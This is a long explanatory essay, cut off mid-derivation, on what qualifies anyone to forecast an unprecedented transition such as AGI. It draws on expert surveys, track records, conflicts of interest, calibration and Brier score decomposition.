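# The epistemology of forecasting: what qualifies a person to predict an unprecedented technological transition

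## What it means to be qualified to make a forecast

The epistemology of forecasting is the study of when beliefs about the future are justified, how to measure the accuracy of the people who hold them, and why anyone should trust another person's forecast. For most subjects, the reason to trust a forecaster is their record. Weather forecasters and election analysts have made many predictions that anyone can compare with what happened. No such record exists for large technological changes without close precedent, yet people regularly forecast them, and others act on those forecasts.

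Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence are the best-documented current example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers that a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters (LEAP) gave in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, dated it to 2050. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, gave a far earlier date for a different event. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

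The two thresholds differ. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A majority of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The AI Futures Project's threshold concerns only one occupation, research. A company reaches it when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep a team of the best humans with no AI.

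The definitions do not explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, and that requires at least as much capability as the panel's AGI. The median panel expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly 20%, though medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. New evidence from the six months between the two sets of answers may explain some of the remaining gap. But neither group has seen AGI arrive, so a reader who has to form a view needs to know what would qualify either group to be believed.

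### The terms

A forecast is a claim about a future event that is definite enough for someone to check later. "An AI model will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030" is a forecast, but "AI will change everything" is too vague to be one. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the essayist Scott Alexander reports a credence of 0.25 that AGI will come by 2027, 0.5 by 2034 and 0.75 by 2045.

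AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but forecasters make that definition precise in different ways. Alexander means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The wording can greatly change the forecast. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a December 2024 survey of published AI researchers with 1,580 usable responses. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance of every occupation being automated at 2098. The two events sound nearly equivalent, and the researchers who ran the survey could not clearly explain the 56-year gap. A forecast date is therefore nearly useless without a definition of the event. Definitions do not explain all disagreement, though. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting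 and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

In 1976, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. At a meeting, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest of the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall other teams at a similar stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. Kahneman's team took about eight more years. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* relates the episode in a passage from a paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo.

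Theестimates on the slips of paper were inside views, based on the particular causes affecting this case, such as the team's members, plans and progress so far. The question about other teams called for an outside view, an estimate based on the record of similar cases. Those other teams were the reference class, the set of past cases with which a new case is compared. The 40% was a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in that class, which here was giving up. The curriculum expert had known the relevant figures all along but had not used them until somebody asked.

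A superforecaster is someone who has ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that are settled within about a year. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel predicted that AGI would arrive in 2047, three years earlier than the experts did. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on these traditional kinds of questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but it is still unclear how far their success will carry over to other kinds.

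### Four senses of "qualified"

Calling a forecaster qualified can mean four different things. A forecaster is right if the event turns out as they said. They are reliable if their method gives accurate results across many questions, including new ones. They are justified if they have good reasons for their credence, given the evidence at the time. They are recognisable as reliable if a layperson who cannot judge the subject can still find out that the forecaster is worth listening to.

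A forecaster can be right without being reliable or justified. Suppose a person rolls a die to choose one of the six years from 2027 to 2032, announces that AGI will arrive in that year, and it does. Many people would now take them for an expert, although another roll would do no better than chance. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how novices can choose between rival authorities, calls such a person a reputational expert, meaning someone whom many people believe to be an expert, whether or not they are one. Goldman defines objective expertise as a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions.

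Conversely, a forecaster can be qualified without other people being able to tell. Goldman considers the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An astronomer can work out today whether that is true, while an ordinary resident can only guess. If the residents had never seen an eclipse prediction tested, they would have no way to tell the astronomer from a crank, even though she is reliable and justified. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one.

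A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it doesn't happen, because one in five such events should not happen. A single outcome therefore reveals little about a forecaster who gives probabilities, and an unprecedented transition will provide only one. A person with sound instincts may also be reliable without being able to give reasons that others could evaluate, and philosophers disagree about whether such reliability is enough for justification.

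A person has forecasting authority when their forecast gives others a good reason to move their own credence towards it. This authority has to rest on reliability or good reasons that others can detect, because nobody knows who is right until the event has settled. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the arguments the rival experts give, the agreement of further experts, appraisals by others (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past track records. Goldman thinks track records may well be the best of these, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only specialists could assess when they were made, such as a prediction in 2000 of an eclipse in 2130. If a person's predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy. Luck becomes a poor explanation when each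 question had many possible answers, as when engineers first worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria are real signs of reliability but denies that laypeople can apply them unaided. Agreement among experts, for instance, is evidence only to the extent that the experts are suitably independent of one another. Scientists rely on each other constantly, and often properly, so judging when they do it too much requires knowledge of the field. Levy argues that in practice people use the criteria to extend trust they already have, and those who started by trusting the wrong sources extend it badly. A track record seems less open to this objection than most of the other signs, at least when the outcomes are as public as an eclipse, but a forecaster of an unprecedented event seems bound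 to lack one.

### What "unprecedented" means

Whether an event has a precedent depends on how one describes it. Every event is new under some description. The American presidential election of 2024 had never been held before, but it was also the sixtieth in a series. McKinsey Quarterly, a management journal, makes the same point about inventions with the example of the music company EMI, which entered the medical market in the 1970s with the CT scanner. The scanner was a ground-breaking device, but it was not unusual for a company to enter a business where it had little experience. EMI's senior management took an inside view, judging the scanner on its own details rather than by how similar ventures had fared, and invested heavily in it, with poor results.

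Superforecasters make a habit of such redescription. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a summary of the advice in a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, includes the principle that "uniqueness is a matter of degree" and recommends looking for comparison classes even in cases like the hunt for one particular terrorist. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers have a strong tendency to do the opposite, treating their problems as unique and so neglecting the statistics of the past, as the curriculum team did.

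But a description that makes an event familiar may not help predict it. If AGI arrives on a Tuesday, for example, records of past Tuesdays won't help forecast the date. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that a forecast's accuracy depends on how similar the process behind the new event is to the process behind past ones. Coin tosses are very similar to past coin tosses, car accidents slightly less similar to past accidents, and political crises less similar still. Narayanan and Kapoor judge human extinction through AI too different from past cases for those cases to supply odds, though they call the difference "a matter of degree, not kind".

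A large change is unprecedented, as the term is used here, when people do not agree that any past case is similar enough to supply a frequency. There are usually several candidate cases, and the forecast depends on which ones the forecaster chooses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, obtained starting probabilities for human extinction through AGI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the classes used and how they were combined.

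### The sceptical argument

These distinctions make it possible to state the case against all such forecasters in a short form:

1. Authority to predict a kind of event requires evidence of success at predicting that kind.
2. Nobody has such evidence for an unprecedented transition.
3. So nobody is qualified to predict one.

AI as Normal Technology contains the closest published version of this argument, though its target is narrower. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to basing public policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI, not to making such estimates as an academic exercise or to help with private decisions. To support something like premise 1, they imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe it, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting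 alien landings. For premise 2, Sarma and colleagues say plainly that the AGI field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies).

The conclusion is that nobody has adequate grounds to defer to another person's forecast about AGI, even though some forecasters may be right, or even reliable. This applies whatever date they predict. Someone who confidently says AGI won't arrive this century needs a qualification just as much as someone who says it will arrive in 2027.

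The argument depends heavily on what counts as a "kind" of event, a term that premise 1 uses and premise 2 relies on. If the kind is broad, such as "advances in computing", premise 2 is false, because people have records of predicting those. If the kind is as narrow as "the arrival of AGI", premise 2 is plainly true, but premise 1 sets a very demanding standard. By that standard, nobody could have had authority about the first moon landing, and if the kind is narrow enough, nobody has authority about next year's election either. The sceptic needs one way of sorting events into kinds that makes both premises plausible. The forecaster's defenders need to show that there is none, or that one premise fails anyway.

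Some of their grounds are directed at premise 1, and would give a forecaster authority without a record at this kind of event:

- People who build a technology understand what drives it, and knowledge of causes can support a prediction even from someone who has never made one before.
- Forecasters whose probabilities have matched the outcomes of many other questions have a general skill, which they bring to new kinds of question.
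- A model that projects measured trends, like the extrapolations of research automation that Lifland and colleagues use, rests on data and assumptions that others can inspect, whatever the record of the person who runs it.
- When many informed people arrive at similar dates by different methods, their agreement is itself evidence.

Others are directed at premise 2, and would supply evidence of the kind that the sceptic says is missing:

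- The transition belongs to wider classes of event that have happened before, and the base rates of those classes give a forecaster a tested place to start.
- Some steps on the way to the transition have already happened, so forecasters can have successes to point to, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, has scored several groups of them against 18 months of AI progress.

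## Technical expertise as a ground for prediction

When politicians want to know where AI is heading, they often ask the people who build it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a statement in which many prominent AI researchers warned of extinction through AI. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed new international measures and gave as a reason that the loudest alarms came from the technology's own developers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the episode to ask how much of such a prediction really comes from technical knowledge. The reasoning behind the deference is short:

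1. The people who build a technology understand it best.
2. The people who understand a technology best can best predict its future.
3. So the people who build a technology are the best qualified to predict its future.

Premise 1 is mostly sound as long as "technology" means existing AI systems. But AGI does not exist yet, and Fisher and Severini cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the point that even detailed knowledge of today's AI leaves the character of AGI uncertain.

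Premise 2 is harder to defend. Seismologists understand faults better than anyone else and can say which regions face the most danger over the coming decades, but they can't name the week of the next large earthquake. Perhaps they would still guess the week slightly better than other people, in which case premise 2 is true of them. But even the best available predictor may be too inaccurate to have any forecasting authority.

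AI researchers seem to be in a similar position to the seismologists. In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants largely agreed on how AI might take over AI research. It would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a project alone, and finally run whole cycles of research. All but two were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion", a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI, as if it followed naturally from that. Despite largely agreeing on the mechanism, they differed widely on when it would happen and how fast.

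Goldman (2018) defines an expert in a domain as someone who can help others solve problems in that domain that they could not solve alone. By that definition, AI researchers are clearly experts in training AI models, but it remains to be shown whether they can also help others predict when AGI will arrive.

### When experience produces good judgment

In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a paper on when to trust a professional's intuition. They had started with opposing views. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting confident professionals who were wrong. They agreed that for intuition to be trustworthy, the environment must be regular enough for observable cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn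 those regularities through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Chess meets both conditions. The rules never change, a position contains all the information that matters, and a serious player sees the results of thousands of games. Weather forecasting is noisier, but the same physics operates every day and similar patterns recur. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year.

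Long-range technology forecasting clearly fails the second condition. Someone who predicts AGI for 2047 will get one result, probably decades later and possibly after retirement. Whether it fails the first condition is less clear. Sarma and colleagues point out that some inputs to AI behave regularly: trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, and "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have held up well. But the date of AGI also depends on discoveries, investors and governments, and a pattern in any of these that has held for ten years may not hold for the next ten.

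Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can have real skill in one part of their work and none in another, and often can't tell where the boundary lies because they feel about as confident in both. A researcher who trains AI models learns within days or weeks whether an idea worked. That feedback should produce good intuitions about the next experiment, but the researcher has had no such feedback on predictions about 2040.

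In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance, and that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases. This looks too strong as a claim about experts in general, given how well weather forecasters do, but it is more plausible for fields that fail Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

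The conditions apply to intuition, though. A researcher who forecasts from an explicit model or a measured trend is asking others to trust the model or trend, which they can inspect. So the failure of the second condition is a reason to doubt a researcher's hunch about the date, but the researcher may have a better basis for a forecast.

### Which field owns the question

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne introduced the term "epistemic trespassing" in a 2019 paper of that name. Trespassers are people with competence in one field who pass judgment on questions in another field where they lack it. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later insisted that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this claim and rejected it. Ballantyne notes that trespassing is especially easy on what he calls hybridized questions,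 which no single field can answer.

The arrival of AGI depends on whether present methods keep improving, whether companies keep paying for the improvement, and whether governments let them. The first question is about engineering, the second economics, and the third politics. Suppose a researcher has a 90% chance of being right about the engineering and a 60% chance on each of the other two. If these are independent, the chance of being right about all three is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 32%. An economist who dismisses AGI after looking only at productivity statistics has a similar problem, since those statistics don't settle the engineering question.

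In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, counts this as a miss. Hinton knew as much as anyone about image recognition, but the need for radiologists also depends on their other duties, on who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, and on how quickly hospitals change.

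In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania applies the same distinction to the whole industry. He argues that the people who said AI would improve very fast have been right, but those who said it would transform the world have yet to be borne out by growth or job losses. Success at predicting AI's progress doesn't automatically carry over to predicting its effects, which depend on how the rest of society responds.

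Economists and AI specialists disagree about how the economy would respond to rapid AI progress. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment strategist Klement summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even when asked to assume rapid AI progress, only the AI specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year. Klement attributes their optimism partly to self-interest. The specialists may also have a more vivid idea of what rapid progress would make possible, while the economists may better understand what slows growth. The result doesn't show which group is right, and answering the question requires both kinds of knowledge.

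Fisher and Severini argue that even the dispute over whether AI will transform society at all rests mostly on assumptions that are not technical. They identify three: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what long-run path technology follows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that every individual technology eventually levels off, but believes that a new one always takes over, keeping overall progress exponential. No one can tell from how chips work whether the next technology will arrive on time. Kurzweil's belief is a claim about history, and people with no engineering training have made it too. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by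 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini argue for a broader view of who counts as an expert on the future of AI. That seems right, but engineers are still necessary on their account. They accept that outsiders have good reason to defer to specialists on whether current systems can keep scaling up, and someone who is wrong about that will get the date of the transition wrong, however much history they know.

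### What an outsider can go on

Outsiders therefore face the novice problem that Goldman described in 2001. They must choose between experts without the knowledge to check what the experts know. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they can use to choose, but three help less with AGI than with, say, a medical question.

Formal credentials mostly certify skills other than forecasting. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal, and describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Many had also given the subject little thought. Katja Grace, who leads the research project that runs these surveys, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them.

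There is also little agreement among experts to rely on. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. The disagreement about the risks of AI is even more striking. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that non-experts can usually trust a consensus among experts, but that this field has none.

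The experts' arguments are easy to find but hard to judge. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow the details may still notice which expert answers the other's objections and which one avoids them. If Fisher and Severini are right, an outsider can do somewhat better here, because the parts of the dispute that concern history and economics require no knowledge of neural networks.

That leaves the experts' track records and their interests.

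### How the predictions of AI researchers have fared

For years the standard evidence on AI experts' predictions was a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They analysed 95 predictions, some decades old, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. If that were true, expertise would seem to add nothing to such predictions.

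The comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. In 2016 Grace reported that the data contained no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached, where 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", exactly the number they had attributed to experts. As a result, several people, including Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Their paper therefore provides no good evidence about whether experts predict AI better than other people. Their finding that predictions cluster at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column.

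Since 2016, AI Impacts has run much larger surveys in which researchers give their own forecasts. The surveys ask separately about machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation. The forecasts for these two thresholds were 56 years apart in the December 2024 survey. The table shows the year by which respondents gave each a 50% chance. The figures up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for December 2024 from Portfolio.

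| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date forecast for occupations should not be much later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues mention two differences between the questions that might matter, but don't claim that they explain the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, including one in which respondents had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

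A second difference in wording is easier to interpret because Grace and colleagues assigned it at random. They asked half of the respondents for the years in which the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. These are two ways of asking for the same information, but for machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years and the second group's in 34. The wording must account for most of that difference.

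A researcher with a settled view of the date would give the same date in either format. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that most respondents had no such view and made up an answer on the spot, as people do in opinion polls on subjects they have rarely thought about. Many of them work on something specific, such as a computer vision program or a robot arm. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations from the 2023 survey and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range is probably a fairer summary of what the researchers believed than either headline date.

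The surveys also asked about dozens of smaller milestones, and the outcomes of many are now known. Alexander checked the 2016 forecasts in 2023 and at first found them impressive. Of the twelve milestones he could score, the researchers had placed six too early and six too late, and they had correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

The researchers surveyed in 2022 did far worse on the same list. Nine milestones had been reached by the time Alexander scored the forecasts, and the median forecast for each was too late. Some had been reached before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

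This result was partly inevitable, because a year after the survey Alexander could only have found milestones that had come early or not come yet. But he also reports that eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges, meaning the researchers had given each less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Good forecasters should expect about three surprises of that size on a list of 32 milestones.

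Alexander suggests that the first group did well and the second badly because researchers may choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something moderately hard, rather than estimate a date. The writer Charles Platt had noticed that forecasts always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away. If the 2016 group said "seven years" about the essay and was right, a group that gave a similar answer in 2022 was bound to be wrong. The data half fit this explanation, since the surveys were six years apart and the typical predicted date moved three years later. The good results of 2016 may therefore have owed a lot to when the survey happened to take place.

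The biggest known miss concerns mathematics. The December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The 2023 survey's answer had been slightly closer, at 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The LEAP panel was more optimistic in 2025, but its median expert still gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

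One event can't refute a median forecast, since half of the probability lies before the median date. But Todd, who had followed AI closely and expected faster progress than most, gave the event only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Researchers whose median was 2054 are unlikely to have given it a much higher chance.

### Unpublished results and vested interests

Defenders of technical expertise can argue that these surveys sampled the wrong people. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers and those companies now publish less. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. The researchers who see the newest systems first may therefore be largely missing from the best data on researchers' views.

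Early access to results can help a person make better predictions. In late 2024, a group of forecasters predicted how well AI would do by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI then announced a score of 24% for its model o3, which already exceeded the median forecast. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher. An OpenAI employee who had seen the score a few weeks earlier could have beaten most other forecasters without being any better at forecasting.

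Insiders' knowledge of unpublished results gives them an advantage only until their company publishes them. It helps a great deal with a question about next year, but probably very little with one about 2045. Insiders also see mainly what their own company is doing. Outsiders cannot check an insider's claim that "you would agree if you had seen what I have seen."

One solution is to let independent researchers look inside AI companies. In 2026 four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI was already speeding up the company's progress. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version because it was proprietary. Readers who rely on METR's judgment therefore can't check it, and METR needed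 Anthropic's permission to go in. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is sensible, but at present the best evidence is inside those organisations, and fully independent forecasters may never see it.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was impatient with people who changed their forecasts only after METR's report, since AI companies had been saying much the same about their own progress for months. The delay was less foolish than he suggests, because before the report outsiders had to rely on the word of companies that profit when people believe them.

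In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says one reason he has said little about the benefits of AI is that companies that do so can sound like propagandists. He also thinks it is bad for people to spend too much time "talking your book", which means promoting what one has invested in.

How much should an outsider discount a forecast from someone with an interest in it? It depends on how likely that person would have been to make the forecast if it were false. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

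new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose a reader's credence in AGI within five years is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and a chief executive would predict it in 90% of cases if it were coming and in 60% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so hearing the executive predict it should raise the reader's credence to about 0.27. Suppose instead that the prediction comes from an employee who stands to lose money by speaking out, and who would do so in 50% of cases if AGI were coming and in 10% if it were not. That ratio is 5, so the credence should rise from 0.2 to about 0.56. The numbers are invented, but they show that a conflict of interest weakens a person's testimony without turning it into evidence for the opposite. If someone would have made the same forecast in any case, it provides no evidence and should leave the reader's credence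 unchanged.

Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would gladly give up his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival.

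Such statements are good evidence of sincerity, but not of accuracy. People who already expected powerful AI soon were presumably more likely to join an AI company, and once there they work with others who expect the same. If Coxon would have come to believe this whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio for his testimony falls back towards 1. It is also easy to find a motive for almost any view. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses company leaders of warning about AI to get regulations that would keep competitors out.

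Comparing the insiders' forecasts with what happened is a better test of whether interests have distorted them. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies, including Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. These misses are less damning than they seem, because the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd, who looked at a broader set of forecasts over 18 months, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and eighteen months would have done quite well. AI researchers and other experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the general public and superforecasters expected even slower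 progress.

Company leaders' interests may well have led them to predict earlier dates, but over this period their forecasts were closer to the truth than those of most people with less to gain. Their boldest claims remain unresolved. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as saying in 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027".

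When AI researchers have made wrong forecasts recently, they have mostly expected progress too late, so outsiders may have less reason to dismiss their forecasts as hype. But a forecaster who is regularly too cautious is still inaccurate, and the direction of the error has changed over time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Overly cautious forecasts are also exposed sooner, because a forecast for 2054 can be proved too late in 2026 but can't be proved too early until 2054 has passed.

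The caution was also limited to certain subjects. Researchers expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but in 2016 they had expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and in 2023 Alexander still counted that as undone. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026. An outsider who responded to the mathematics result by moving every AI forecast earlier would be changing the economic forecasts without evidence that they were wrong.

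## Calibration and what a score can show

Hinton's prediction about radiologists was definite enough to be proved wrong. A single outcome can rarely show that a probability forecast was wrong, but many outcomes can show that a forecaster's judgment was poor. This would be the case if someone gave each of a hundred unrelated events a 20% chance and sixty of them happened.

Experienced forecasters often base their authority about AGI on good calibration across hundreds of questions whose answers are now known. But a forecaster can be well calibrated with very little knowledge of how the world works, and in theory with none.

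### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure of a forecaster who gives probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

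Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for 100 events, of which 30 happen. Forecaster A says 30% every time. A is off by 0.7 on the 30 events that happen and by 0.3 on the 70 that don't, so A's score, the average squared error, is (30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09) ÷ 100 = 0.21. Forecaster B says 10% for fifty of the events, of which 5 happen, and 50% for the other fifty, of which 25 happen. B's score is (5 × 0.81 + 45 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.17.

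Both are perfectly calibrated. But A needed to know only that about 30% of such questions come true, while B could also tell which ones were more likely to. This ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't is called discrimination. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), separated it from calibration by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

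Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

Calculating calibration error and discrimination starts with grouping the questions that received the same probability. Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, averaged over all the questions. Discrimination is the squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Base uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

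A third forecaster, C, sorts the questions exactly as B does but says 30% where B says 10%, and 70% where B says 50%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

C's probabilities are always 20 percentage points too high, which gives C the same score as A, but C is much more useful. Anyone who has seen C's record can subtract 20 points from the next forecast and get B's answer, whereas no adjustment to A's forecasts will show which events are more likely. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines calibration error as how much a forecaster's score would improve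 if someone corrected the probabilities, and discrimination as how far the corrected forecasts beat those of a person who only repeats the base rate.

The correction can be made while results are still coming in. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, study a simple running adjustment that replaces a forecast of 70%, for example, with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions when the forecaster said 70%. They prove that the adjusted forecasts eventually beat the originals by the whole calibration error, whatever the events are. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, because expertise consists in sorting cases well.

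A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Someone who says 1% for each of a thousand events, ten of which happen, scores about 0.01 and may know nothing about any of them. Nobody can expect a score below 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin. So a forecaster with a score of 0.05 may be very good or may have answered easy questions, and only a comparison with other people on the same questions can show which.

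### Why sincerity pays

A scoring rule should not tempt people to say something other than what they think. The Brier score passes this test. Suppose a forecaster's credence is p and she states q. By her own lights she should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

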